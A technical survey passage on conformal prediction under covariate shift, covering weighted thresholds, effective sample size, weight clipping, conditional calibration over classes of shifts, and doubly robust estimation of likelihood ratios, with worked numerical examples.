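Suppose 90 of 100 calibration examples have weight 0.5 and the other 10 have weight 5.5. The weights sum to 45 + 55 = 100, and their squares sum to 22.5 + 302.5 = 325, so the effective sample size is 100²/325, or about 31. For a target of 90%, the standard deviation of coverage between calibration samples is about 5.4 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 100 equally weighted examples.

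The formula is only a rule of thumb, because it leaves out how the weights relate to the scores. A large-sample variance formula from Pournaderi includes this relationship. In the example, the standard deviation is 5.4 points if weights and scores are unrelated, but 6.9 points if all the misses fall among inputs with weight 5.5, which makes the 100 examples equivalent to only about 19. Inputs that were rare in the training data tend to have both large errors and large weights, so the second case is quite plausible.

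### Test inputs must lie where calibration inputs do

The theorem requires the likelihood ratio to be finite at every input that can occur, a condition called overlap. If a hospital calibrates on adults and then admits children, the likelihood ratio for a child is infinite. Reweighting the adult scores gives no information about errors on children, so the only valid prediction set for a child is the set of all answers. If an estimated ratio gives the child a finite weight, the method may return an interval that looks ordinary but has no coverage guarantee.

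*Conformalized Survival Analysis* (2021) compares this requirement to the overlap condition in causal inference, where every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving each treatment. It warns that intervals become unstable when the weights are extreme, even if the overlap condition holds.

Small shifts in many input variables can together greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose the inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables and the mean of each shifts by half a standard deviation. With d variables, the average squared likelihood ratio is exp(d/4), so the effective sample size is roughly n/exp(d/4), where n is the number of calibration examples. With 1,000 calibration examples, the effective sample size is about 82 for ten variables and about 7 for twenty.

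### Coverage with the calibration sample actually drawn

The weighted guarantee averages over calibration samples as well as new inputs, so coverage can fall below the target for a particular calibration sample. In Pournaderi's simulations with known weights, this happened with the plain weighted threshold for about half of all calibration samples. This is expected when coverage is centred on the target, but it is a poor basis for a safety claim. Weighting also makes coverage vary more between calibration samples. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, found heavier tails in the distribution of coverage on four public datasets when they used weights to correct an artificial shift.

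*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses rejection sampling to turn the calibration data into independent draws from the shifted distribution. If the likelihood ratio w never exceeds B, the method keeps each calibration example with probability w(Xᵢ)/B. It then picks the smallest threshold for which an exact binomial confidence bound on the miscoverage is at most α. This gives a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, meaning that miscoverage is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample. With 100 remaining examples, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the prediction sets may miss at most 4 of them, where an average guarantee would allow about 10.

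This leaves only about n/B examples, so a ratio of up to 21 reduces 2,100 examples to about 100. The result also depends on chance, so two analysts with the same data can get different prediction sets.

Park and colleagues also handle uncertain weights. Given an interval for each weight, they assume the highest value for examples the set misses and the lowest for examples it covers. On nine shifts between image collections, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, this method's average error was between 4.9% and 7.8%. Weighted conformal prediction with estimated weights had an average error above 10% on five of the nine shifts, with a maximum of 11.6%. The stronger guarantee roughly doubled the size of most sets. On a shift to sketches, the average set had 40 of the 345 possible labels, compared with 19 for weighted conformal prediction. On infographics, where the classifier was wrong 71% of the time,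 the average set had 216 labels.

Pournaderi and Xiang instead bound the miscoverage of the weighted threshold itself. If the likelihood ratio is at most B, then with probability at least 1 − δ the miscoverage is at most

α + (√(2B log(4/δ)) + 2C) · √(B/n).

The constant C is universal, but its value is unknown, so the bound cannot give a numerical guarantee for a particular prediction set. The bound is also loose. With B = 4, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 calibration examples, the terms that don't involve C already add 11.8 percentage points to α.

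Pournaderi's bounds of September 2026 have no unknown constant. The proof considers one fixed threshold q, at which miscoverage would be α + γ. The computed threshold can fall below q only if the weighted share of calibration scores below q is at least 1 − α, when it should be about 1 − α − γ. This share is a single average of independent terms, so standard inequalities bound the probability of such a deviation by exp(−2nγ²/B²). In the case above, this adds 4.9 points to α. Running the weighted method at the higher level 1 − α + γ guarantees miscoverage of at most α for most calibration samples.

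A sharper version depends mainly on the average ratio over the fraction α of new inputs with the highest ratios, and much less on the maximum B. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and 1% of the test population. The maximum ratio is 21, but the relevant average for α = 0.05 is 5.2. The table shows how much wider the sets in this example are than those from the uncorrected weighted threshold, for δ = 0.05.

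| Calibration examples | Rejection sampling | Weighted threshold at a raised level |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37% | 19% |
| 5,000 | 18% | 10% |
| 20,000 | 8% | 5% |

Rejection sampling does better when the ratio is high for a large part of the test population. In simulations with a smooth shift and 2,000 examples, its sets were 2 to 5 percentage points narrower on the same scale.

Some coverage error is unavoidable. Pournaderi proves that, for any method with a single threshold, there are score distributions for which coverage deviates from the target by an amount proportional to √(K²α(1 − α)/n), where K² is the average squared likelihood ratio over the calibration distribution. The follow-up paper of November 2026 shows that the error of the weighted threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if and only if K² is finite, regardless of the maximum ratio. If K² is infinite, the error shrinks more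 slowly, and for one class of heavy-tailed ratios, halving it can take eight times as much data instead of four.

### Clipping the largest weights

When a few ratios are extreme, we can cap them at some value B and accept a small bias in exchange for more stable thresholds. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, analyse this method. Capping removes a total weight of

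Δ = average of max(w(X) − B, 0) over the calibration distribution,

and average coverage falls by at most Δ. Since the uncapped ratio averages 1, Δ is also 1 minus the average capped ratio, so the user can estimate it from inputs without labels. Running the weighted method at the level 1 − α + Δ, plus an allowance for estimation error, restores the guarantee, both on average and for most calibration samples.

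One of their examples has an input x spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a likelihood ratio of 1/(2√x). The ratio has no upper limit and K² is infinite, but Δ is only 1/(4B). With a cap of B = 10, Δ is 2.5%, so a user who wants 90% coverage would aim for 92.5%. For 99% coverage the cap must be above 25, since otherwise the raised level would reach 100%. A higher cap requires more calibration data because it makes the threshold less stable.

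Wang and Goel tested clipping on wildlife camera photographs, where the task was to identify one of 182 species at locations that were not in the training data. Over 30 trials with an 80% target, unweighted split conformal prediction had coverage well below 80%. Weighted conformal prediction averaged close to 80% both with and without clipping, but coverage varied least between trials with clipping. With caps of 40 and 80, average coverage fell well below the target. Clipping therefore helps only if the cap is low enough, and Wang and Goel caution that ordinary cross-validation can be unreliable for choosing it.

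In Pournaderi's subgroup example, a cap of 1 removes almost all of the subgroup's extra weight and loosens the coverage guarantee by one percentage point, so the method must target 4% miscoverage to guarantee 5%. With 2,000 calibration examples, rejection sampling with this cap gives sets 12% wider than the uncorrected ones, compared with 37% without a cap. The loss in coverage is small because the subgroup is only 1% of the new inputs. For the same reason, the sets could miss the true answer for every member of the subgroup and still meet the 95% target, so the guarantee does not protect the group whose share has grown most.

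## Coverage over a whole class of shifts at once

A user can name a class of covariate shifts and require the same prediction sets to have 90% coverage under every shift in the class. This is a broader guarantee than that of weighted conformal prediction, which protects against one shift that the user can describe. It is weaker than coverage at every input, which would protect against all shifts but which no method can guarantee with useful sets. Gibbs and colleagues proposed this approach in 2023 and published it in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in 2025. Their method, conditional calibration, fits a threshold that varies with the input and comes from the same family of functions as the shifts.

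### Conditional coverage as a collection of weighted averages

Let f be a function that gives each input a weight. The weighted coverage error of a prediction set C is

E[f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))],

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} equals 1 if the set contains the true answer and 0 if it does not. Conditional calibration starts from an equivalence: coverage is exactly 1 − α at every input if and only if this error is zero for every f.

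In the clinic example, a single threshold covers 95% of younger patients, who make up 80% of the total, and 70% of older ones. With f = 1 for everyone, the error is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0, because the excess coverage for younger patients cancels the shortfall for older ones. With f = 1 for older patients and 0 for younger ones, the error is −0.04, so this choice of f reveals the shortfall.

If coverage equals the target at every input, the weighted average of the errors is zero for every f, because every error is zero. For the converse, Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, sets f to +1 where coverage is above the target and −1 where it is below, so the errors cannot cancel. In the clinic example, this f gives an average of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. If the average is zero for this f, coverage equals the target at every input,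 except on a set of inputs with probability zero.

If f is never negative, dividing the weighted coverage error by the average weight E[f(X)] gives the coverage under the covariate shift with likelihood ratio f(x)/E[f(X)], minus 1 − α. For the older patients this is −0.04/0.2, or −20 percentage points, because their coverage is 70% instead of 90%. A weighted coverage error of zero therefore means exactly 1 − α coverage under the corresponding shift, and by the equivalence, conditional coverage is the same as coverage under all covariate shifts.

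Gibbs and colleagues relax the goal by replacing "every f" with "every f in a class F". The choice of class determines the guarantee:

| Functions in the class | Guarantee when the error is zero for all of them |
|---|---|
| Constants | Marginal coverage |
| Group indicators (1 inside the group, 0 outside) and their combinations | Coverage within each group |
| Constants, a known likelihood ratio and their combinations | Coverage both before and after that shift |
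| All functions | Conditional coverage |

A class built from d basis functions contains infinitely many shifts but imposes only d conditions. If the error is zero for f₁ and for f₂, it is zero for every linear combination of the two, such as 2f₁ + 5f₂. In the clinic, the indicators for younger and older patients cover every change in the shares of the two groups, but not a change within a group, such as an increase in the share of older patients who are over 80.

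Econometricians had used the same device to test statements about conditional averages, and computer scientists who study fairness call the analogous property multiaccuracy. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the target to weights that depend on the answer as well as the input, so the target can include coverage among patients whose blood pressure barely fell. This extension is unnecessary for covariate shift, because the likelihood ratio depends only on the input.

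### A quantile regression that includes the new input

Split conformal prediction is a quantile regression with a constant threshold, fitted to the calibration scores and a guessed score for the new input. Conditional calibration keeps the guessed score and allows a richer threshold:

1. Choose d basis functions of the input, and let F be all their linear combinations.
2. For a new input x and a candidate answer y, compute the score S = s(x, y) and add the pair (x, S) to the n calibration pairs.
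3. Find the function g in F that minimises the total pinball loss over all n + 1 pairs.
4. Keep y in the prediction set if S is no larger than g(x).

There is no need to run step 3 for every candidate, since a search over possible scores finds the largest one that passes.

To see why this works, take any f in F and move the threshold from g to g + εf, for a small number ε. The new threshold is also in F, so it cannot have a lower loss than g, which is the minimiser. Each pair with a score below its threshold contributes αf(Xᵢ) to the slope of the loss, and each pair with a score above contributes −(1 − α)f(Xᵢ). If no score lies exactly on the threshold, the slope must be zero, which gives

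Σ f(Xᵢ) · (1{Sᵢ ≤ g(Xᵢ)} − (1 − α)) = 0,

where the sum runs over all n + 1 pairs. The weighted coverage error within these pairs is therefore zero for every f in F at once. With f equal to the indicator of the over-60s, for example, exactly 90% of the over-60s among the n + 1 pairs have scores below their thresholds.

This result extends to the new input because the n + 1 pairs are exchangeable. Suppose the guessed answer is the true one. The regression treats all the pairs alike, so the expected error of the new pair equals the expected average over all pairs, which is zero. The true answer enters the prediction set exactly when its score is at most g(x), so the weighted coverage error of the prediction set is zero too.

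In practice some scores do lie exactly on the threshold, as the k-th smallest score does in split conformal prediction. These count as covered, which can only raise coverage when f is non-negative. Gibbs and colleagues' theorem therefore gives a lower bound for every non-negative f in F with a positive average:

P_f(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where P_f means that the new input comes from the distribution shifted by f. This holds for any model, any score and any sample size, provided the calibration examples are independent draws from one distribution. The user does not need to know which shift in the class will occur.

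The upper bound requires the scores at each input to have a continuous distribution. A threshold with d free coefficients can then pass exactly through at most d of the n + 1 scores, so for every f in F the weighted coverage error is at most

d/(n + 1) · E[max |f(Xᵢ)|],

where the maximum is over the n + 1 inputs. For a constant threshold, d = 1 and f = 1, so the bound is 1/(n + 1), as for split conformal prediction. Both bounds average over calibration samples, so a particular sample can still give coverage below the target.

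### Ten groups

If F consists of the indicators of K groups and their combinations, the theorem becomes

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≤ 1 − α + K/((n + 1) · P(G))

for each group G. The groups may overlap. Suppose there are ten groups, each containing 10% of patients. With 999 calibration examples, the slack is 10/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.1, so with a 90% target the theorem says only that coverage in each group is between 90% and 100%. With 9,999 examples the slack is 0.01, and coverage in each group is between 90% and 91%.

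The slack describes how far coverage may overshoot. It is pessimistic for groups that do not overlap, because it allows for all ten scores on the threshold falling in the same group. With such groups, the regression splits into ten separate problems with one such score each, and the slack at n = 999 is only 0.01. If the groups overlap, d is the number of independent basis functions. In one simulation, Gibbs and colleagues asked for coverage on every interval with endpoints in 0, 0.5, 1, …, 5. These 55 intervals are all combinations of ten half-unit pieces, so d is 10.

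Mondrian conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues described in 2003, calibrates non-overlapping groups separately. Each group's coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples in the group. The groups in the survey data used in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) had between 32 and 355 calibration examples. With a 90% target, the upper limit on coverage is 93.0% for the smallest group and 90.3% for the largest, while the exact rank formula gives 90.9% and 90.2%.

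Mondrian conformal prediction can handle overlapping groups only by dividing them into disjoint cells, one for each combination of memberships. In *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, Aldirawi and Guo (2026) point out that m groups can produce 2^m cells. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 cells, so 9,999 calibration examples would leave fewer than ten per cell on average, and many cells would have fewer than the nine needed for a finite threshold at α = 0.1. Aldirawi and Guo show that, in those cells, no deterministic rule can do better than an infinite threshold if it uses only the cell's own examples, ignores their order and is valid for all exchangeable data. Any improvement has to come from pooling examples across cells, as a regression on the group indicators does.

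### Quantile regression without the new input

*Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) had already used quantile regression for overlapping groups, but fitted it to the calibration data alone. The method starts from an initial threshold and adds an adjustment for each group that contains the input. If the initial threshold is 4 mmHg and the adjustments are 2 for the over-60s and 3 for diabetics, a diabetic over 60 gets a threshold of 9. The method finds all the adjustments in a single minimisation of the pinball loss.

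With unlimited data and continuous scores, this gives exact coverage in every group. If coverage among diabetics were too low, raising their adjustment would reduce the pinball loss, so the loss would not be at its minimum. Gibbs and colleagues credit Jung and colleagues with first connecting the slope of the pinball loss to coverage in this way.

The method works well when there are many examples per group. Jung and colleagues simulated data with ten binary input variables that defined 20 overlapping groups, some with much noisier answers than others. With 15,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, their method had almost exactly 90% coverage in all 20 groups over 50 runs. A single threshold covered the noisy groups too rarely and the less noisy ones too often. The method of Barber and colleagues, which uses the largest threshold among the groups an example belongs to, covered nearly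 all groups too often. The pattern was the same for income predictions from US census data for California, with groups defined by race and sex. *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (2024) also tested Jung and colleagues' method on 20 overlapping groups and found near-perfect coverage in each, with intervals about as long on average as those from split conformal prediction.

A second algorithm from Jung and colleagues also controls coverage among patients who receive the same threshold. Without this, 90% coverage among diabetics could be an average of 80% for those with a small threshold and 100% for those with a large one. The algorithm repeatedly looks for the combination of group and threshold with the largest error, weighted by the combination's size, and corrects the threshold there. In the simulation, its coverage missed the target by up to one percentage point.

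Fitting to the calibration data alone overfits, which can push coverage below the target. Suppose the data fall into separate groups with ten calibration examples each, so that d/n is 0.1. At α = 0.1, the ninth smallest score in each group minimises the pinball loss, and a new example is covered with probability 9/11, or 82%. With 20 examples per group, the 18th smallest score gives 18/21, or 86%. Including the new input in the fit corrects this. With ten examples per group, the threshold becomes the largest score, and coverage is 10/11, or 91%.

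Simulations by Gibbs and colleagues show the same pattern for overlapping groups. Ordinary quantile regression had notably low coverage when d/n was 0.05 or 0.1, while conditional calibration stayed close to the target coverage over a wide range of d/n. In *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) fitted a linear quantile regression to 300 examples with a target error rate of 10%. The error rate was visibly above the target with 15 or 30 input variables and more than twice the target with 90, even though the linear model was correct.

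The same paper offers repairs that do not need the new input. One is to fit the regression at a higher level, chosen so that the right share of calibration examples is covered when each is left out in turn. In the paper's simulation, no level was high enough once d/n exceeded about 0.1, so it also penalises large coefficients. The proof that these repairs work assumes a linear model with Gaussian inputs and a sample size that grows in proportion to the number of variables, although the repairs also did well on real data. Conditional calibration needs no such assumptions. Its plain version can cover much too often in high dimensions, but a randomised version removes the excess.

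The theoretical guarantees are harder to compare because Jung and colleagues bound the coverage error for most calibration samples, whereas conditional calibration guarantees coverage on average over samples. For ten groups of 10% each and 9,999 examples, the rate in Jung and colleagues' bound is about 98 percentage points before any constants, so the bound is uninformative. Duchi proves a much sharper bound for the same regression, without assuming anything about the distribution of scores, and shows that its rate is the best possible. That rate is about 19 points here, again before an unspecified constant. The simulations are therefore better evidence than either bound about how ordinary quantile regression behaves at realistic sample sizes.

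### Classes with infinitely many dimensions

A larger class protects against more shifts, but the prediction sets become useless once the class is large enough. If the threshold function has d ≥ n + 1 free coefficients, it can generally pass through all n + 1 scores, including the guessed one. The guessed score then equals its own threshold whatever the candidate answer is, so every answer enters the set. This is how the impossibility of exact conditional coverage appears in this method.

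Performance worsens well before that point. Gibbs and colleagues simulated outcomes unrelated to the inputs and let the threshold depend on an increasing number of irrelevant variables. Average coverage stayed at the target, but the prediction sets became longer. The largest weighted coverage error for a given calibration sample also grew, though considerably more slowly than with ordinary quantile regression.

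To use an infinite-dimensional class, the regression has to include a penalty on complicated thresholds. The main example is a kernel class, whose functions are combinations of smooth bumps. With the Gaussian kernel, the bump centred on x₀ is K(x₀, x) = exp(−γ‖x − x₀‖²), and a larger γ makes it narrower. The threshold is then the sum of two parts:

- a linear part with d basis functions, which has no penalty and represents the shifts the user cares about most;
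- a kernel part g_K, which adds λ‖g_K‖² to the loss, where the norm ‖g_K‖ is larger for functions that vary more sharply and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty changes the slope condition. For a shift f = f_K + f_Φ, with a kernel part and a linear part, the weighted coverage error is no longer zero. Coverage is instead

P_f(Y ∈ C(X)) ≈ 1 − α − 2λ · E⟨g_K, f_K⟩ / E[f(X)],

where ⟨g_K, f_K⟩ is the inner product of the class, a measure of how closely the two functions align. The right-hand side is a strict lower bound, and coverage can exceed it slightly because of scores that lie exactly on the threshold. For a bounded kernel and continuous scores, this excess shrinks roughly in proportion to d log n/(λn).

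If f lies entirely in the linear part, f_K is zero and the gap disappears. A user who puts the most important shifts in the linear part therefore gets essentially exact coverage for them and approximate coverage for the rest.

The formula simplifies for a shift towards the neighbourhood of x₀, where f is the bump K(x₀, x). The inner product of any kernel function with the bump at x₀ is the function's value at x₀, so the gap is 2λ · g_K(x₀) divided by the average of the bump over all inputs. Suppose λ = 0.005, the bump averages 0.2, and the kernel part raises the threshold at x₀ by 1 unit. The gap is then 2 × 0.005 × 1/0.2 = 0.05, and coverage around x₀ is 85% instead of 90%. If the kernel part lowers the threshold by 1 unit, coverage is 95%. This happens because the penalty keeps the threshold from rising far enough where scores are large and from falling far enough where they are small.

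Every quantity in the formula can be estimated from the fit to the calibration data. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the estimation error is at most of order √(d log n/n) for all shifts in the class simultaneously, if the functions f have bounded norm and an average size above a fixed threshold, and the expected loss curves upwards around its minimum. Since combinations of Gaussian bumps can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, the method can give an approximate coverage figure for almost any shift a user might propose, though that figure may not be close to 90%.

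*SpeedCP* (2025) applies the kernel theorem to shifts that depend on a low-dimensional summary of the inputs, estimated from data. Errors in the summary do not invalidate coverage for shifts defined by the estimated summary, but they make the guarantee carry over less well to shifts defined by the true one. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) analyses conditional calibration with a finite-dimensional class under a covariate shift whose likelihood ratio is bounded above and below. It compares the fit with an ideal score, which is the original score minus its true 1 − α quantile at each input. Zero is the correct threshold for this score at every input, so conditional calibration should come close to conditional coverage if the class contains the true quantile function.

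### Functions with a limited slope

Gibbs and colleagues also consider the class of all Lipschitz functions, which are functions whose slope never exceeds some limit. The Lipschitz constant Lip(f) is the steepest slope of f. With a penalty of λ times the steepest slope of the threshold, coverage satisfies

P_f(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − λ · Lip(f)/E[f(X)].

With λ = 0.01, an f with a steepest slope of 2 and an average of 0.4 would lose at most 5 points of coverage. A constant f has slope zero and loses nothing, so marginal coverage still holds. Steeper functions represent more concentrated shifts, for which the bound is weaker. The user can compute the worst possible loss from the formula without estimating anything about the fit.

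The upper bound on coverage is much weaker than for kernel classes. It includes an error for scores that lie exactly on the threshold, and the bound on this error shrinks very slowly when there are many input variables. With one or two variables, halving the bound on this error takes about 16 times as much data, ignoring logarithms. With ten, one of its terms shrinks like n^(−1/20), so halving that term takes about a million times as much data. Gibbs and colleagues doubt that their bound is tight, but warn that coverage can be far above the target in moderate or high dimensions, and use kernel classes in their experiments on real data.

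### Predicting crime rates

The Communities and Crime data record the violent crime rate and demographic features of US communities. Gibbs and colleagues used nine features: population, unemployment, median income, four racial percentages and two age percentages. They fitted a linear regression to 650 communities, calibrated on another 650, tested on the remaining 694, and repeated this for 200 random splits. The target was 90% coverage.

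They assumed a user who wants equal coverage across communities with different racial make-ups. The unpenalised part of the class therefore contained a constant and the four racial percentages, so d = 5. The penalised part was a Gaussian kernel class with γ = 4 on all nine features, which the dataset already scales from 0 to 1. They chose λ by cross-validation on the calibration data.

They then measured coverage with each racial percentage as the weight f. With the percentage of Black residents as f, a community that is 40% Black counts four times as much as one that is 10% Black. Conditional calibration had the target coverage under all four weightings and on the unweighted data, while split conformal prediction had it only on the unweighted data. Conditional calibration also came closer to the target than split conformal prediction in the 50%, 30% and 10% of communities with the highest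 share of each racial group. The guarantee does not apply to these groups of communities because the class contains no indicators for them, but weighting by the percentages moves the thresholds toward values that give the target coverage.

For features other than race, the kernel formula estimated local coverage around each community. The estimates were below 90% for communities with older populations and above 90% for those with high median incomes. They closely matched the coverage measured on test data at two communities chosen for a detailed check. Scores on the threshold caused about half a percentage point of excess coverage.

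The local weights had an effective sample size of about 275 out of 694 test communities, so the estimates describe coverage over broad neighbourhoods rather than for communities almost identical to the one at the centre. Localized conformal prediction, which gives more weight to calibration examples near the test input, had similar coverage under the same two local shifts, but its theory provides no estimate of how far coverage will be from the target.

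The theory requires a fixed λ, so it does not apply when λ is chosen from the calibration data. In a separate simulation with 200 calibration examples and 50 input variables, average coverage was close to the target level whether λ was fixed in advance or chosen by cross-validation. The simulation measured only average coverage, over 20 trials.

A second comparison on the crime data shows how much the initial score matters. Gibbs and colleagues calibrated three scores, with the threshold now a linear function of all nine features. Two of the scores came from estimated quantiles and already adapted to the noise at each input. With those two, split conformal prediction still deviated from the target coverage under weightings by single features, although the deviations were fairly small for the score from linear quantile regression. Conditional calibration removed the remaining shortfalls in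 coverage, and its intervals were about as long as those from split conformal prediction. With the third score, from ordinary linear regression, split conformal prediction gave noticeably longer intervals than conditional calibration.

### Identifying treatments from images of cells

The second experiment used RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of cells from 51 laboratory experiments on four cell types. The task is to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells received. Conditions vary slightly between experiments that should be identical, so a classifier is more accurate on some than on others.

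Experiments cannot serve as groups for a new image if nobody has recorded which experiment it came from, so Gibbs and colleagues learned a substitute from the images. They took a neural network trained on 37 of the experiments and randomly split the images from the other 14 into a training half and a test half. They used part of the training half to fit a simple model that estimates the probability that an image came from each experiment. These probabilities became the basis functions of the class, and the rest of the training half became the calibration data. A treatment's score was the total probability the network gave to the treatments it ranked higher.

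With a target of 90%, the coverage of split conformal prediction varied widely across experiments and cell types, while the coverage of conditional calibration was close to the target in every one. The result was almost the same when the researchers replaced the probabilities with the 70 directions in which the network's internal features varied most, so the method did not depend on one particular choice of basis functions.

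The calibration and test images came from the same 14 experiments, so the results do not show what would happen in a new laboratory run. Images from a fifteenth experiment could have features that the learned probabilities do not represent, and the theorem would not apply to them.

### Choosing the class in advance

The main objection to conditional calibration is that the class of shifts is hard to choose. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that the class is usually unknown, and that choosing it requires precise knowledge of the shifts to expect. It also reports that in its experiments the method's prediction sets were much larger than optimal, partly because the guarantee is stronger than average coverage. The simulation with irrelevant variables supports this second objection, and a user who adds basis functions to be safe will get longer sets.

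Gibbs and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the problem to choose the class of shifts. When that knowledge is incomplete, their kernel formula partly helps by estimating how much coverage would drop under any proposed shift in the kernel class, so the user does not have to get the class exactly right. In the crime example, the map of estimated coverage showed low coverage in communities with older populations, which the user had not asked to protect.

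A user who does not know which shift is coming can still use the estimates by looking for the neighbourhood with the lowest coverage. Weighted coverage errors add up, so coverage under a mixture of local shifts is a weighted average of the coverage under each one. If local coverage is at least 85% around every point, coverage is also at least 85% under every shift built by adding local bumps with positive weights.

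Coverage could still be lower than any of the estimates under a shift concentrated on a region much narrower than the bumps. The estimates are also least reliable where calibration inputs are rare, because the proof requires each f to have an average size above a fixed minimum. These rare inputs may be the ones that become common after a shift. A user who chooses a finite-dimensional class without a kernel part gets no estimate for shifts outside that class.

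A user who finds a weak spot in coverage can add a basis function for it and refit. The theorem then no longer strictly applies, but Gibbs and colleagues consider small adjustments acceptable in practice if the user doesn't repeat them so often that the thresholds overfit the sample. Choosing the class on one labelled sample and calibrating on another restores the guarantee but leaves fewer examples for calibration.

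## Coverage when the shift must be learned from unlabelled data

Weighted conformal prediction requires the likelihood ratio, and conditional calibration requires a class of shifts chosen in advance. Users often know neither, but they may have unlabelled inputs from the new population, such as the records of patients who have just started the drug. They can estimate the shift by comparing these records with the calibration inputs, but methods that do this lose the exact finite-sample guarantee.

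### Why no exact guarantee survives

*Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) and *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) prove that this loss is unavoidable. Suppose a method has average coverage of at least 1 − α in the new population under every covariate shift, without being told the shift. Yang and colleagues show that almost every possible answer is then in its set with probability at least 1 − α. If answers can be any number, the expected length is infinite. Requiring exact coverage at a single input causes the same problem, but here it arises even for average coverage.

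The proof uses a prediction set to test whether a change in population is a covariate shift. The test takes a new patient, observes the outcome, and rejects covariate shift if the outcome falls outside the set. If the set is valid under every covariate shift, the test rejects with probability at most α when the change is a covariate shift. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that, for continuous data, any such test also rejects with probability at most α when the change is not a covariate shift. Now suppose that every new patient's blood pressure falls by about 500 mmHg, whatever the calibration data look like. The test still rejects with probability at most α, so the set must contain values near 500 with probability at least 1 − α. The method receives no outcomes from the new population, so it would produce the same sets if blood pressure did not fall by this much.

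Extra knowledge about the shift avoids the problem. Park and colleagues' finite-sample guarantee for uncertain weights assumes a limit on how sharply the likelihood ratio can vary. In a randomised trial, the experimenter sets each patient's chance of treatment and therefore knows the ratio. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020), by Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès, uses this to get exact coverage when every patient follows the assigned treatment.

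### Turning a classifier into weights

The usual way to estimate the ratio is to pool the calibration inputs with the new inputs and train a classifier to tell them apart. Let p(x) be the classifier's probability that x comes from the new population. By Bayes' theorem,

w(x) = p(x)/(1 − p(x)) · (number of calibration inputs)/(number of new inputs).

Suppose the clinic has 1,000 calibration patients, 800 younger and 200 older, and 500 new patients, 200 younger and 300 older. Of the 1,000 younger patients, 200 are new, so a good classifier gives p = 0.2. The odds are 0.25, and multiplying by 1,000/500 gives a weight of 0.5. Of the 500 older patients, 300 are new, so p = 0.6, the odds are 1.5 and the weight is 3. Both weights equal the true ratios. The factor of 2 cancels in the weighted quantile, so using the odds alone would give the same result.

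The formula magnifies errors when p is close to 1. Raising p from 0.60 to 0.62 increases the odds by 9%, but raising it from 0.97 to 0.99 triples them, from 32 to 99. A classifier can rank inputs almost perfectly and still produce badly wrong weights if its probabilities near 1 are slightly off.

Instead of using a classifier, one can estimate the two input densities separately and divide them, but this works poorly with many input variables. Qiu and colleagues also find classifiers more flexible, because density estimators may need adjusting when inputs mix continuous and discrete variables.

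### How errors in the weights reach coverage

If weighted conformal prediction uses an estimated ratio, average coverage falls below the target by at most the estimate's mean absolute error over the calibration distribution. Wang and Goel attribute this bound to Lei and Candès.

Suppose the clinic's classifier returns probabilities of 0.24 and 0.56 instead of 0.2 and 0.6. The weights are then about 0.625 and 2.5 instead of 0.5 and 3. The mean absolute error is 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, so under the bound, coverage could fall by up to 20 percentage points.

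The actual loss is much smaller. The wrong weights correspond to a population that is 50% older instead of 60%. With Gaussian errors and a large calibration sample, the threshold for that population covers 98.7% of younger patients and 81.3% of older ones. Coverage in the real new population is 0.4 × 0.987 + 0.6 × 0.813 = 88.3%, a loss of 1.7 points. This loss equals the 10% of weight assigned to the wrong group times the 17-point gap in coverage between the two groups.

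Errors in the weights therefore matter only to the extent that coverage is uneven across inputs. If the score already accounted for the greater variability of older patients, one threshold would cover both groups equally often and wrong weights would do no harm. Lei and Candès use this by combining estimated weights with a score based on estimated quantiles, as in conformalized quantile regression. Coverage then approaches the target as the data grow if the estimates of either the quantiles or the weights converge to the true values.

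### Combining two estimates of coverage

Yang and colleagues improve on this with a doubly robust method, which combines two estimates so that errors in one matter less when the other is good. For a candidate threshold θ, let m(θ, x) be the probability that the score at x is at most θ. There are two simple ways to estimate coverage in the new population:

- average the calibration examples that θ covers, with estimated weights ŵ;
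- fit a model m̂ to the calibration scores, and average m̂(θ, x) over the new inputs.

The doubly robust estimate starts from the model and uses the weights to correct it:

average of m̂(θ, x) over the new inputs + average of ŵ(x) · (1{S ≤ θ} − m̂(θ, x)) over the calibration examples.

With unlimited data, the doubly robust estimator's error is the average over the calibration distribution of (ŵ(x) − w(x)) · (m(θ, x) − m̂(θ, x)). If either factor is zero everywhere, the error is zero.

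The original clinic threshold covers 95% of younger and 70% of older patients, so its true coverage after the shift is 80%. If the weights are wrong, at 0.625 and 2.5, they alone give an estimate of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 82.5%. If the model is also wrong, estimating coverage of 93% for younger and 75% for older patients, it alone gives 0.4 × 0.93 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 82.2%. The combined estimate corrects the model's figure by the average of true minus estimated coverage under the wrong weights, which is 0.5 × 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.05 = −1.5 points. The result is 80.7%, an error of 0.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the weights alone and 2.2 for the model alone.

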